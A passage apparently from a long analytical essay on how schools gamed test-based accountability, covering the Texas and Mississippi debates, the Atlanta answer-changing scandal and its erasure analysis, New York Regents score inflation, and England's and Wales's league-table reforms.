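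In *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*, Haney (2000) made the much stronger claim that a substantial part of the rise in pass rates across Texas was an illusion. Haney calculated that by the late 1990s nearly 30% of black and Hispanic students were repeating ninth grade, and only about half of minority students were progressing from ninth grade to graduation. The number of tenth-graders who took the test as special-education students, and so did not count in the ratings, nearly doubled between 1994 and 1998.

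The pass rate on the tenth-grade test rose from 52% to 72% in those four years. Critics who repeated Haney's calculation with the same data and method found that dropouts and special-education exemptions together explained none of the 20-point rise. Carnoy (2000) confirmed that Texas held back a strikingly high share of ninth-graders and that the share had grown, but found that the growth began well before the state introduced the test, which also weakens Haney's case. Holding back a quarter of ninth-graders every year would keep the pass rate misleadingly high, but it would push the rate up over time only if the share held back grew. Haney's figures are therefore better evidence that Texas's pass rate was misleadingly high than that exclusion caused it to rise.

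The economist David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler found that after Florida introduced its test, schools became more likely to classify poor and previously low-scoring students as disabled, in categories that exempted them from the test count. The pattern was concentrated in schools with many poor students.

Figlio's other study compared the punishments of students suspended for the same incident, because a simple count of suspensions could reflect weak students misbehaving more when a test is coming. It covered 41,803 incidents, each involving two suspended students, in 504 schools over four years. In 60% of the incidents, one student received a longer suspension than the other. Low scorers got harsher punishments than high scorers all year, but Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) reports that the gap grew substantially around the test. It grew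 only in grades that took the test, so general tension in schools at that time of year can't explain it.

A Florida official replied that the incentive had disappeared in 2002, when the state began to reward improvement instead of overall performance. That change should have helped, since a weak student can improve as much as a strong one, but a school would still benefit if the students it expected to improve least were absent.

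### Did accountability pressure help students later?

Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, followed Texas high-school students of the 1990s into college and work, whereas most checks on test gains use another test. They estimated how close each year group's school was to a change in its rating, then compared year groups in the same school that had faced different amounts of pressure. They could do this because the state kept raising the pass rate schools needed.

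Schools at risk of the lowest rating, "Low Performing", raised their students' scores on the high-stakes tests. Those students were later more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned more at 25. This is some of the best evidence that pressure to raise a score can produce learning that matters outside the test. But schools close to getting a higher rating produced no overall benefit, and their lowest-scoring students later did much worse in education and earnings.

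Deming and colleagues trace the difference to how schools responded. Schools trying to avoid the lowest rating gave weak students more mathematics teaching. Schools hoping for a better rating were more likely to place weak students in special education, where their scores did not count. Deming (2016) notes more generally that schools may choose whatever raises scores most easily, and the arithmetic suggests why the easiest method would differ between these two groups of schools.

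Suppose two schools each have 200 students and need to raise their pass rates by five points. The first, where 80 students pass, can get from 40% to 45% by helping 10 more to pass or by leaving 23 who would fail out of the count. The second, where 150 pass, can get from 75% to 80% by helping 10 more or by leaving out only 13. Excluding students is therefore much more attractive to the second school. It is also easier to hide there, because 13 new disability labels attract less attention than 23.

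The new classification may also have directly harmed the weakest students in the second school, if it led to less demanding courses. Students in the first school were fortunate that there were too many of them to exclude. The results concern schools close to a rating threshold, so they don't show how the Texas system affected students in schools with a secure rating.

### Mississippi's fourth-graders

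The most recent dispute about who takes a test concerns a legal, public policy. In 2013 Mississippi passed a law requiring schools to hold back third-graders who fail a reading test, along with more teacher training and reading coaches. The state then rose from 49th to ninth in fourth-grade reading on NAEP. Holding back weak third-graders changes who is in fourth grade, which could also have raised the scores, but many people took the rise as proof that Mississippi's children had learned to read better.

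Wainer, Grabovsky and Robinson (2026), in *On education miracles in general (and those in Mississippi in particular)*, attribute most of the improvement to this and call it "gaming the system". A critic of the reforms writing for the National Education Policy Center cites a national review of reading laws by Westall and Cummings as support, interpreting it as showing that scores rose mostly in states that hold third-graders back. Real learning could also explain that pattern, since the threat of repeating a year may make schools and parents work harder, and children who repeat get another year of teaching.

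Mississippi also differs from El Paso because the children it holds back normally reach fourth grade a year later and can take NAEP then. Suppose the weakest tenth of children would average 157 on NAEP and the rest 227, for an overall average of 220. If schools hold back the weakest tenth for the first time, that year's fourth-grade average rises to 227. The next year, schools hold back the weakest tenth again, and last year's repeaters reach fourth grade. If the extra year has raised the repeaters' scores by 20 points, to 177, the average is 0.9 × 227 + 0.1 × 177 = 222, which is 2 points above the original average instead of 7. To keep the full 7-point increase, the repeaters would have to gain 70 points and average 227 like the other children.

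Mississippi's average rose by about 10 points between 2013 and 2019 and was still at its 2019 level in 2024, so the absence of weak students alone is unlikely to explain most of the rise. About half of the rise came by early 2015, before the new rule had held anyone back, though schools may have started holding back more children in anticipation.

One defender of the state, on Ravitch's *Paul Thomas More About the Mississippi Miracle* (2026), also disputes the idea that Mississippi held back more children only after 2013. If it was already holding back many, the policy changed the fourth grade less than the sceptics assume. The same defender points out that white eighth-graders in 43 states did significantly better than Mississippi's in 2013, but in only seven states by 2024. Repeating third grade delays a child's arrival in eighth grade but doesn't prevent it. After adjustment for students'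 backgrounds, Mississippi also ranked first in mathematics in both grades in 2024. Robinson has acknowledged an error about the state's ranking and said that the three would remove two sentences from their article.

The Argument's *A lot of people are way too eager to declare Mississippi a myth* defends the gains, but it started from the same concern that selection might explain them. A more cautious critique, the National Education Policy Center's *Inside the Mississippi Marathon*, accepts that Mississippi's scores improved but notes that the state caught up with the country partly because scores elsewhere fell. It also argues that commentators have overlooked how much test preparation happens in third grade.

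The retention policy probably made the fourth-grade gains look somewhat larger than they were, but the evidence doesn't support calling them mostly an illusion. Comparing children born in the same year, whatever their grade, would measure the policy's effect much better. NAEP records students' ages, but it tests by grade, so a child repeating third grade doesn't take the fourth-grade test with other children of the same age.

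## Atlanta: teachers and principals who changed the answers

At dozens of Atlanta schools, staff changed weak students' wrong answers to correct ones, rather than keeping those students away from the test as El Paso's administrators had done. Georgia's Criterion-Referenced Competency Test (CRCT) was a multiple-choice exam for grades 1 to 8 that helped decide whether a school met its federal targets. In 2010 the governor appointed three special investigators, whose team conducted more than 2,100 interviews. *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, by Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, describes organised misconduct as far back as 2001.

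### Hall's targets

Beverly Hall became superintendent in 1999 and gave every school its own yearly targets, on top of the federal ones. A school might have to cut the share of students failing mathematics by two percentage points and raise the share "exceeding" the standard by three. The second requirement was sensible in principle, because it gave teachers a reason to help students who were already sure to pass. But the district based each target on the scores of the previous year's students in the same grade, so a weak class that followed a strong one started behind. Low-scoring schools also had to improve faster than others.

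A school that met 70% of its targets earned a bonus of $50 to $2,000 for every employee, including the bus drivers. Hall received tens of thousands of dollars in bonuses over the years. Wilson and colleagues concluded that the bonuses gave staff little reason to cheat and that fear was a much stronger motive. Hall gave principals three years to meet their targets and replaced 90% of them during her time in office. Principals put teachers with low scores on improvement plans, and teachers believed that only higher scores would get them off the plans. At a compulsory yearly celebration in the Georgia Dome, the staff of successful schools sat on the floor near the stage and everyone else sat in the top tiers. One principal made a teacher crawl under a table at a staff meeting because her students had scored badly.

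Much of this pressure was official policy, and people who had not cheated described it too. The evidence for it therefore does not come only from people who confessed and had a reason to blame their superiors.

### How a false score raised the next target

Suppose 50% of a school's fourth-graders can really pass, good teaching adds one point a year, and each target is three points above the last reported result. An honest school reports 51% in the first year, two points short of its 53% target. It misses the next target, 54%, by two points as well, and the gap stays the same every year after that.

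Suppose a school cheats just enough to meet each target. In the first year the target is 53% and the true pass rate is 51%, so the school has to falsely add two percentage points. In the second year the target is 56% and the true rate is 52%, so it has to add four. By the tenth year it is reporting 80% when 60% of students can pass. If a new principal stopped the cheating that year, the reported rate would drop to 60% from 77% the year before, and the principal would appear to have made a good school much worse.

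Wilson and colleagues call the result a house of cards. They write that because scores had been false for several years, staff had to cheat more each year to match the previous year's result, and even more to beat it.

The pressure also spread between schools. Michael Milstead, a middle-school principal, found that many students who arrived with high CRCT scores were several grades behind in their work. A middle school that tested these students honestly would seem to have undone the elementary schools' progress. According to one complaint, the principal of Parks Middle School told his staff that the elementary schools were cheating and that Parks would keep looking bad unless its teachers cheated too.

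### The newspaper's analysis

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution questioned the district's results as early as 2001, when almost half of the district's 68 elementary schools raised their pass rate by 30 points or more in at least one subject and grade. The district credited better teaching and did not investigate. In December 2008 the newspaper reported statistically improbable gains at one Atlanta school, and the following October it identified a dozen schools with score changes it called less likely than picking the right lottery numbers.

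Some of these changes were drops in scores. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution used earlier scores to predict how each grade would do, and published lists of surprising results. On one list, Bethune Elementary's fifth-graders did much worse in reading than predicted. As in Chicago, a sudden drop could be a sign of cheating the year before.

By then the state had found its own evidence. Eleven students at Deerwood Academy had improbably good results when they retook the mathematics test in the summer of 2008, and their answer sheets had many corrected answers. The district hired a lawyer to investigate. On 6 July 2009 Hall told the state in a signed letter that this part of the investigation was complete and had found no evidence that anyone had altered answers. But the lawyer had not finished, and had told two of Hall's officials so in writing.

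### Counting erasures

In Chicago, Jacob and Levitt had to infer cheating from patterns in the recorded answers. Georgia's testing contractor, CTB/McGraw-Hill, still had the spring 2009 answer sheets and could scan them for the faint marks left by erased answers. Students changing their own answers sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, while someone with the answer key changes only wrong answers to right ones. The contractor therefore counted each student's wrong-to-right changes, averaged them by class and compared the averages with the state norm.

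The Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *GOSA CRCT Analysis Report* (2010) gives the rule. If students across the state average μ wrong-to-right changes with a standard deviation of σ, the contractor flagged a class of *n* students whenever its average was above

μ + 3σ/√*n*

The √*n* allows for class size, because one unusual student affects the average of a small class more than that of a large one.

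In fourth-grade mathematics, μ was 1.87 and σ was 2.44. For a class of 25, the threshold was 1.87 + 3 × 2.44/5, or about 3.3 changes per student. Education Next's *Atlanta Grades* mentions a fourth-grade class whose mathematics tests averaged 27 wrong-to-right changes out of 70 answers. If that class had 25 students, its average was 51 standard deviations above the norm.

Wilson and colleagues put the odds of a class reaching seven standard deviations at one in 390 billion. That figure assumes that a class is a random draw of the state's students, which it isn't. A mathematics coach at one flagged school said he had told students who were short of time to mark B or C and come back later to correct it. Advice like that could get a whole class flagged. The rule should flag about one class in 740 by chance alone, but the average Georgia school had 4% of its classes flagged, about thirty times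 as many. The excess was probably a mix of cheating and innocent causes. The contractor warned that a flag was only a reason to look for other evidence.

But innocent habits can't plausibly explain Atlanta's results. In 52 of its 90 elementary and middle schools, the contractor flagged more than a fifth of the classes, compared with 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of Georgia. Many Atlanta classes were 20 to 50 standard deviations above the norm.

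The next year, the state sent monitors to the schools with the worst results, so that year's test provided a further check. The table shows the percentage of classes flagged, rounded to whole numbers.

| School | Flagged in 2009 | Flagged in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Parks Middle | 90% | 4% |
| Gideons Elementary | 88% | 25% |
| F.L. Stanton Elementary | 83% | 7% |
| Venetian Hills Elementary | 75% | 2% |
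| Cook Elementary | 41% | 5% |
| BEST Academy | 4% | 19% |

Several principals said the publicity had made students afraid to use their erasers. This may explain part of the fall, but it doesn't fit the last two rows, where flags fell at Cook and rose at BEST Academy. Between the two tests, the district moved Cook's principal, who Wilson and colleagues found had organised cheating there, to BEST. BEST had no state monitors in 2010 because it had looked clean in 2009.

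Erasure analysis only detects cheating that involves changing an answer. Teachers in grades 1 and 2 read the questions aloud, and some stressed the right option. Sass, Apperson and Bueno (2015), in *The Long-Run Effects of Teacher Cheating on Student Outcomes*, looked for this by subtracting wrong-to-right changes from each student's correct answers, which gives roughly the number the student got right at first. In schools with many flagged classes in both years, this number fell sharply in grades 1 and 2 once monitors were present, but hardly changed in grades 3 and above.

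### How the staff did it

The district first left the inquiry to a commission of local leaders, who never saw the state's erasure analysis. The governor's investigators used that analysis to decide whom to question. *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (Office of Governor Nathan Deal, 5 July 2011) reported that the investigators had found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined and named 178 educators, 82 of whom had confessed. The 178 included 38 principals. Some had taken part, and the investigators thought others should have known about the cheating.

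Those numbers are the investigators' findings, not court verdicts. Six of the principals refused to answer questions, and the investigators counted this as an implied admission, as civil law allows. But the investigators did not rely on statistics alone. At Adamsville Elementary, where the contractor had flagged 27.8% of classes, they interviewed 11 people and made no finding of cheating.

Parks Middle School had the highest share of flagged classes in Georgia. Christopher Waller became its principal in 2005. The next spring, a teacher named Damany Lewis used a razor blade to open the plastic around the test booklets, copied them, and resealed the plastic with a cigarette lighter. Colleagues used the copies to give students the answers. After each day's test, a group of teachers changed wrong answers to right ones. The group grew from two teachers in 2006 to at least seven in 2009.

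The school's testing coordinator would not have allowed this, so Waller made sure the coordinator was away, once by taking him out for a "retirement lunch". Lewis first photographed the coordinator's office so that he could put everything back in its place. The share of eighth-graders passing mathematics rose from 24% to 86% in Waller's first year. Hall praised the school in public, and a charitable foundation that knew nothing about the cheating paid Waller $10,000 to stay.

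Other schools used simpler methods. Some teachers pointed to the right answer or read answers aloud, and some seated weak students where they could copy from strong ones. Staff at some schools laid a transparent sheet with the correct answers over each answer sheet so they could change answers faster, or met at weekends to change them together. In one classroom, a boy who sat under his desk and refused to take the test still passed.

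Some of Atlanta's progress was real. Between 2002 and 2009, its eighth-graders gained 14 points in reading on NAEP, more than those in any other city district measured. Outsiders run NAEP, so changing answers on the CRCT can't have produced that gain. Atlanta may well have been teaching reading better while falsifying its results, but its CRCT scores could no longer show how much students had improved.

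### What happened to people who complained

Fear led staff to cheat and kept the cheating going, because reporting it was dangerous. Jackie Boyce monitored the 2009 test at two schools. At one, he saw teachers pointing out answers and recorded it on the official form. Sharon Davis-Williams, the regional director in charge of the school, gave him blank forms and told him to fill them in without those notes, because the public could ask to see the forms. At the other school, students told Boyce that their teacher had given them the answers. Davis-Williams accused him of pressuring the children and put a reprimand in his file.

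Milstead raised the mismatch between scores and schoolwork at a meeting in May 2008. Tamara Cotman, another regional director, berated him for it. She later told him that the district no longer needed him, and he resigned. At Parks, Waller got rid of three teachers who had complained or given evidence against him.

At a meeting in November 2010, Cotman also gave principals forms headed "Go to Hell" and told them to write to anyone they resented, including the governor and the investigators. A principal who described this to a lawyer working for the district lost her post 17 days later, though the district reinstated her after the local media reported it. Cotman said the forms were for relieving stress and that she had begun the demotion months earlier.

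The district had warnings. In 2006 an investigator it had hired, Reginal Dukes, concluded that Parks students had practised the topic of a state writing test in advance. Dukes said Hall asked him at a meeting whether he had direct proof or a confession, and he had neither. Hall denied attending, although Dukes's billing records list her. The district took no action over the cheating, and Waller remained principal for three more years.

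Because the district punished people for coming forward, demanding direct proof of cheating almost guaranteed that none would arrive. Each honest employee had to weigh a likely reprimand against a small chance of changing anything. The erasure analysis got around this problem because it didn't require anyone inside the district to speak first. Once investigators could show teachers the figures for their own classes, many confessed.

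### Racketeering charges

In March 2013 a grand jury indicted Hall and 34 other educators for conspiracy under Georgia's racketeering law, which lets prosecutors treat many separate offences as the work of one criminal organisation. Most pleaded guilty to lesser charges. Hall denied any wrongdoing and died of cancer in March 2015 without standing trial. Twelve others stood trial, and on 1 April 2015 the jury convicted 11 of them of racketeering and acquitted the other, a teacher.

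The judge, Jerry Baxter, had warned the defendants to expect stiff punishment unless they admitted guilt and gave up their right to appeal. Two did and avoided prison. One of the two, a former elementary-school teacher, received five years' probation and a year of home confinement at night, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta Public Schools cheating scandal*. Three regional directors, Cotman, Davis-Williams and Michael Pitts, refused. Each received 20 years, seven of them in prison, and a $25,000 fine, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Five lower-ranking defendants received prison terms of one to two years, according to Education Week. The last defendant, Shani Robinson, was pregnant when the jury convicted her. In September she received a year in prison and four years' probation. Baxter let her remain free while she appealed (Mitchell, 2015, *Judge Sentences Final Defendant in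 Atlanta Schools Test-Cheating Case*).

Critics objected to prosecuting schoolteachers under a law written for organised crime, and to the length of the sentences. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that two weeks after the sentencing, Baxter called the three directors back to court and cut their prison terms from seven years to three. In 2019 Robinson, who maintained her innocence, published a book with the journalist Anna Simonton that accused the authorities of criminalising educators. She later told WSB-TV that she had been facing 25 years in prison.

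Charging the directors with racketeering is easier to defend than charging the teachers. Investigators said Cotman threatened people's jobs if they did not raise scores by any means possible, which is hard to describe as an individual lapse. A first-grade teacher had much less power over what the district did. The sentences depended heavily on whether defendants would admit guilt, so they are a poor guide to how much each person had done. Other places were far more lenient. Chicago dismissed the teachers it caught, and in El Paso, García went to prison while several subordinates who had helped him did not.

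Nine of the 11 appealed. Cotman and Angela Williamson, a fourth-grade teacher, argued that Baxter had given the jury too much leeway, but they lost in the state appeals court (Superville (2017), in *Two Atlanta Educators Convicted in Test-Cheating Scandal Lose Appeals*). In October 2018 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear their case, and they became the first of the 11 to begin their prison terms, Education Week reported. The other appeals continued into the 2020s. The last five defendants, including Davis-Williams, Pitts and Robinson, apologised to the children of Atlanta's schools and gave up their remaining appeals in return for staying out of prison. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the lead prosecutor, Fani Willis, had by then become the county's district attorney.

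### What the false scores cost students

A falsely high score can harm a student by hiding the need for help. Wilson and colleagues say that some Atlanta children could not get special educational assistance because their reported scores were too high. Sass and colleagues examined whether students did worse in later years if someone had changed their answers.

Of the 11,553 students in classes flagged in 2009, over a third had two or fewer wrong-to-right changes in reading, because teachers mostly corrected the answers of weaker students. Sass and colleagues therefore looked at each student separately. They counted a student's answers as altered if the number of changes in any subject was above the 95th percentile for 2013, when the cheating had stopped. The threshold was more than four changes in reading or language arts, or more than five in mathematics. By this standard, 7,064 students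 probably had their answers altered, and 3,728 of them were still in the district's schools in autumn 2014.

The count of 7,064 students is rough. It probably includes some who erased their own answers, since up to 5% of honest students would exceed the threshold in each subject, and perhaps as many as 15% would exceed it in at least one of the three. It also leaves out children whose teachers told them the answers.

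Sass and colleagues then compared these students' later scores with those of students with the same background and the same score in 2010, the first test with monitors. Students with altered answers scored 0.06 to 0.14 SD lower in reading and 0.06 to 0.12 SD lower in language arts. Sass and colleagues describe this as a one-time loss of about a quarter to a half of what a middle-school student normally learns in a year, or one to two times the loss from having a new teacher for a year instead of one with five years' experience.

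In mathematics, children who had been in grades 1 and 2 in 2009 later scored 0.06 to 0.10 SD lower, but older children showed no consistent loss. Attendance fell by at most about a day a year, and behaviour hardly changed.

The comparison group is the weakest part of the study. Ideally, Sass and colleagues would have compared each student's progress before and after the cheating, but many students had no genuine scores from before 2010. They had to use other students for comparison, but students whose answers had not been changed were usually stronger to begin with, and schools that the state did not investigate had fewer poor children.

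Matching students on their 2010 scores helps, but one test is an imperfect measure of ability. Two children might both score 40 in 2010 even though one usually scores 35 and the other 45. A cheating teacher would have been more likely to help the first child, who would also do worse the next year even if the cheating had caused no harm. This bias would make the estimated losses largest in comparisons within the same classroom, where teachers had chosen whom to help, and Sass and colleagues generally found that pattern. But teachers also favoured weaker students when altering mathematics answers, and older children showed no clear loss in that subject, so the bias probably doesn't explain all of the estimated losses.

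The study may also understate the harm. If a child missed out on extra help in the year after the 2009 test, the damage would already have lowered the child's 2010 score. The study compares children with equal 2010 scores, so its estimate leaves out that damage. Sass and colleagues suggest lost remedial help as one way cheating could cause later losses, but they did not test this.

### New York's kinder form of cheating

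In New York, teachers inflated scores in a way that sometimes helped the student. To graduate, high-school students there had to pass several state exams, called Regents exams, usually with a score of at least 65. Until the early 2010s, teachers marked the exams at their own schools. Many questions required written answers, so a teacher whose student scored 63 could reread an essay and award two more marks.

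In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), Thomas Dee, Will Dobbie, Brian Jacob and Jonah Rockoff looked for inflated exam scores in New York. If teachers mark honestly, the number of students at each score should change smoothly, with about as many students on 64 as on 65. Instead, far fewer students than expected scored just below the pass mark, and far more scored on it or just above. From the size of these differences, Dee and his colleagues estimated that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the cut-offs.

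In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking exams that fell just short, and soon afterwards it stopped teachers from marking their own students' papers. The spike then disappeared. The researchers had a better comparison than Sass and colleagues because they could see what happened to students with similar results before and after teachers lost the power to help them.

Raising a student's score over the pass mark increased the chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but reduced the chance of taking more advanced courses by about 10 points. The extra marks likely let students close to dropping out get a diploma, but also let stronger students, who would otherwise have studied the material again and retaken the exam, move on without understanding it properly.

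Dee, Dobbie and colleagues found no sign that school sanctions or bonuses for teachers had caused New York's score inflation, which was already common before No Child Left Behind. Teachers there seem mainly to have wanted to spare students they knew from failing by a mark or two. Atlanta's teachers changed answers largely to protect themselves and their schools, and a false CRCT score gave a child nothing as valuable as a diploma. But the New York results mean that where teachers mark exams that decide their own students' futures, removing the threats to teachers' jobs would not be enough to stop them from inflating scores.

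## England and Wales: league tables kept, changed and abolished

England and Wales had almost identical school systems until 2001, when Wales stopped publishing league tables of its secondary schools. England kept its tables and in 2016 replaced their main measure. The two countries therefore provide evidence on the effects of removing a proxy and of redesigning one.

### Five good passes

Students in England and Wales take GCSEs, a separate qualification in each subject, at 16. From 1992 the government published every school's results each November, and newspapers used them to rank schools, usually by the share of students with at least five GCSEs at grade C or better. Grades then ran from A* down to G. *A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2010) explains that a school's funding depended on how many students it enrolled, so a school that parents avoided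 could lose money. From 2006 England's main measure required the five GCSEs to include English and mathematics.

As in Chicago, this gave schools a reason to concentrate on students near a cut score, in this case the border between C and D. Schools could also raise the figure by moving students to vocational courses that counted in place of GCSEs. Some counted as four GCSEs, so a student who passed one needed only one more C to reach five. According to Tes, an education magazine, the number of teenagers taking courses treated as equivalent to GCSEs rose from 15,000 in 2004 to 575,000 in 2010.

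Alison Wolf, a professor who reviewed vocational education for the government in 2011, blamed the tables for much of this growth. She found that many of the courses had neither the content nor the teaching time of the GCSEs they replaced (GLA Intelligence's *The Wolf Report on Vocational Education*, 2012). Some neither qualified students for more advanced courses nor helped them get a job. Wolf also found that research did not support the common claim that vocational courses improved grades in other subjects, which weakens a possible defence of easier courses as a way to motivate weak students (Tes' *Purge of Ofqual and the ‘useless qualifications’ in ministers’ sights*).

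The first recommendation of Wolf's review was that the government should decide which qualifications could count in the tables, though Wolf did not want schools to stop teaching vocational courses. From 2014 the tables counted only approved vocational courses, each as one GCSE at most, and no more than two per student.

### How Progress 8 works

Progress 8, which the government announced in 2013 and first published for all schools in 2016, replaced the pass rate with an average. It adds up a student's grades in eight slots, with English and mathematics normally counting double, so the total is worth ten grades. It then subtracts the national average total for students with the same results at the end of primary school, and divides the difference by ten. A student with 45 points, whose peers averaged 40, gets +0.5. The school's score is the average for all its students.

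In a hypothetical school with 150 final-year students, Dev is heading for four Cs, including English and mathematics, and Ds in everything else. Ella is heading for Es throughout and Finn for Bs. Under the old measure, one grade higher in history would give Dev a fifth C, enough to pass, and add two-thirds of a percentage point to the school's pass rate. The same improvement by Ella or Finn would add nothing. Under Progress 8, it would add 0.1 to the score of any of the three. Teachers still have a reason to help the student who can gain a grade with the least effort, but that student could be at any level of attainment.

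If schools had been favouring students near the border, those students should have lost ground to others after the change. Burgess and Thomson (2020), in *School accountability and fairness*, tested this with six years of results from every state school in England, four before Progress 8 and two after it. Compared with borderline students, those below the border gained 0.06 SD in English and mathematics, and those above it gained 0.01 SD. Burgess and Thomson also surveyed more than 400 school leaders and teachers, whose answers suggested that schools had shifted extra sessions from borderline students towards those falling behind.

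The researchers call the results supportive "but not clinching". Schools knew about the new measure three years before it took effect, so some may have changed their behaviour early. The government was also reforming GCSEs at about the same time. The exam regulator holds national results roughly steady from year to year, so the study can show which students gained relative to others but not whether students as a whole learned more.

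The effect was small partly because colleges and employers never adopted Progress 8. They still ask for a C, now called a grade 4, in English and mathematics. A teacher who gives extra help to a student just below that grade may be doing what is best for the student, so some of the attention to borderline students was probably not gaming.

### New ways to raise the score

An empty slot scored zero, so schools had a strong incentive to fill all eight. Burgess and Thomson found large changes in the qualifications students took, mostly because schools replaced courses that did not count with ones that did. In 2016 more than 100,000 students took the European Computer Driving Licence, a basic course in office software that schools could teach in three days. Limiting each course to the value of one GCSE had reduced the reward for choosing easy courses, but schools could still use them to fill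 a slot quickly. The government stopped counting the Licence in the tables from 2018.

Only three of the eight slots were open to any approved subject. Three others had to come from a list of academic subjects that included sciences, languages, history and geography. In *Key stage 4 performance measures and targeted RISE extension* (2026), the Department for Education concedes that this structure has "hampered progress" in other valuable subjects, including the arts.

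An average also makes a school's score more vulnerable to a few very low results. Suppose five of the 150 students stop attending and take no exams, although their primary results predicted 40 points each. Each scores −4.0. If the other 145 students average zero, the school's score is −0.13. To make up the loss through teaching, the school would have to raise the other students' results by an average of 1.4 grades each.

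Taking the five off the school's roll would be easier. A student's results count for the school where they are enrolled in January of the final year, so a school that persuades parents to withdraw a child before then avoids the loss. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, calls this "off-rolling" when it serves the school's interests and not the child's. Ofsted reported in 2018 that about 19,000 students had left their school between the last two years of compulsory secondary education, and that about half of them did not reappear at another state school.

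Many of these students must have left for ordinary reasons. The Education Policy Institute, a London research group, tried to allow for this in *Unexplained pupil exits from schools* (2019) by setting aside moves with a likely family reason, such as a new address. It estimated that about one in twelve students who finished school in 2017 had left a school at some point without such a reason. The rate was about the same for those who finished in 2011, well before the government announced Progress 8, and about one in fourteen for those who finished in 2014. The rise after 2014 may therefore not be due to Progress 8.

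The old measure also rewarded schools for removing students, as the pass rate did in El Paso. Progress 8 changed which students a school gained most by removing. A student who missed the threshold by one grade used to lower a school's score as much as one who never sat an exam, but under Progress 8 the student who sits no exams lowers it far more.

The government has since limited how much a single student can lower a school's average (Department for Education, *Secondary accountability measures*, 2025). Schools therefore gain less by removing such a student, but any student who makes less progress than the school's average still lowers it. Researchers at FFT Education Datalab, which studies English school records, have proposed dividing responsibility for a student's results among schools according to the time spent at each. A school that removed a student in the fifth year would then still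 be responsible for most of the result.

### Progress 8 in 2026

No school received a Progress 8 score in 2025 or 2026, because the calculation needs each student's results from age 11 and the government cancelled the primary tests of 2020 and 2021 during the pandemic. The tables have relied mainly on Attainment 8, which is the total of a student's grades in the eight slots and does not account for where the student started. Kenney (2026) reports in *9 things we learned from 2026 key stage 4 data* that grammar schools, which select students by ability, therefore dominate the top of the tables again. Progress 8 can return in 2027, because the students taking exams that year took their primary tests in 2022.

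In February 2026 the Department for Education also proposed changing the slots, reserving two for science and two for "breadth". Students would fill the breadth slots with subjects from two of three groups: humanities, creative subjects and languages. The department also suggested an additional progress measure for students who start secondary school far behind. The Association of School and College Leaders objected that the breadth rule would be a "straight-jacket" when schools were already short of teachers in some of the favoured subjects (ASCL's *Key Stage 4 performance measures and targeted RISE extension* (2026)).

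The government had promised a decision by the summer but missed that date, and on 30 November it opened another consultation that included Progress 8. In *New curriculum makes school unmissable and builds vital skills* (2026), the Department for Education now says the changes would give students more freedom to take creative, technical and vocational qualifications. Two days later, Kenney's *DfE to ‘carefully monitor’ progress 8 reforms, minister says* (2026) reported fears that humanities could take a "significant hit". If the slot rules decide which subjects earn a school credit, any revision will probably benefit some subjects at the expense of others.

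### Wales stops publishing

The Welsh government announced in July 2001 that it would stop publishing league tables, but it left the rest of the system largely unchanged. Students still took GCSEs, inspectors still visited schools, and local authorities still received each school's results and questioned schools about them. Schools could also publish their own results. Burgess and colleagues found that 12 of 17 secondary schools in Cardiff did so, and that the five that did not had worse results than the local average.

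Burgess and colleagues matched 193 Welsh schools with 193 English ones that had similar results, poverty, funding and surroundings. They compared students who took GCSEs in 2000 and 2001, when everyone expected the league tables to continue, with students who took them from 2004 to 2008 and had chosen their courses after the Welsh announcement. In the table, one GCSE point is one grade in one subject.

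| Average for matched schools | 2000–2001 | 2004–2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCSE points per student, England | 38.7 | 44.5 | +5.8 |
| GCSE points per student, Wales | 38.6 | 42.2 | +3.6 |
| Five good passes, England | 46.4% | 54.7% | +8.3 |
| Five good passes, Wales | 49.8% | 54.6% | +4.8 |

Results in Wales rose, but by less than in England. After adjusting for students' earlier test scores, school spending and other differences, Burgess and colleagues estimated that ending the tables lowered Welsh results by 1.92 grades per student and reduced the share of students with five good passes by 3.4 percentage points. The drop in grades equals 0.09 standard deviations of individual students' results. They calculated that this was about as harmful as adding eight students to a class of 30.

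The loss depended strongly on the ability of a school's students, which the study measured with tests at age 14.

| Schools, by students' earlier scores | Effect on GCSE points | Effect on five good passes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −3.2 | −7.3 |
| Second quarter | −1.9 | −4.2 |
| Third quarter | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| Highest quarter | −0.7 | −0.5 |

The estimates for the highest quarter are too small to distinguish from zero. Schools with few poor students and schools at the top of the old tables also showed no clear effect. These schools were already popular and had little to lose from a ranking. If competition for students had driven the results, the loss should have been greater where parents had more schools to choose from, but it was not. Burgess and colleagues think public embarrassment is a more likely explanation, since Welsh head teachers no longer had to see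 their schools at the bottom of a list in the local newspaper.

### Did Welsh students learn less?

English schools were under pressure to raise their GCSE results, so those results can't serve as an audit test of English progress. Perhaps Welsh schools taught just as well after 2001 and merely stopped teaching to the exam.

Burgess and colleagues answer this by comparing the two outcomes. Newspapers ranked schools by five good passes, not by average points, so if English schools had merely been gaming the ranking, Wales should have fallen much further behind on passes than on points. Relative to the spread between schools, Wales fell behind by 0.24 SD on passes and 0.23 SD on points. Extra attention to the C/D border therefore can't explain most of the difference. It may explain some of it in the schools with the weakest students, where Wales fell behind by about 0.5 SD on passes and 0.4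 SD on points, although the margins of error overlap.

This answer works less well against other kinds of score inflation, because a student's points and the number of passes come from the same qualifications. Months of practice on past papers would raise both, as would entering students for generously graded vocational courses, which counted towards each.

Burgess and colleagues consider these courses too small a share of total points to matter. In England in 2006, the weakest tenth of students got 9.5% of their points from them, and students in the middle got 4.3%. But 4.3% of a typical total of about 44 points is 1.9 points, as much as the estimated effect. Welsh schools used such courses too, so only a difference in their use or value could have contributed to the gap. England introduced a new set in 2005 and Wales followed in 2007. The gap peaked at 3.9 points in 2006 and fell to 2.0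 in 2008. The new courses may well have caused part of that peak. They probably did not cause the whole gap, because the gap was also clear in schools with fairly able students, who took few of these courses.

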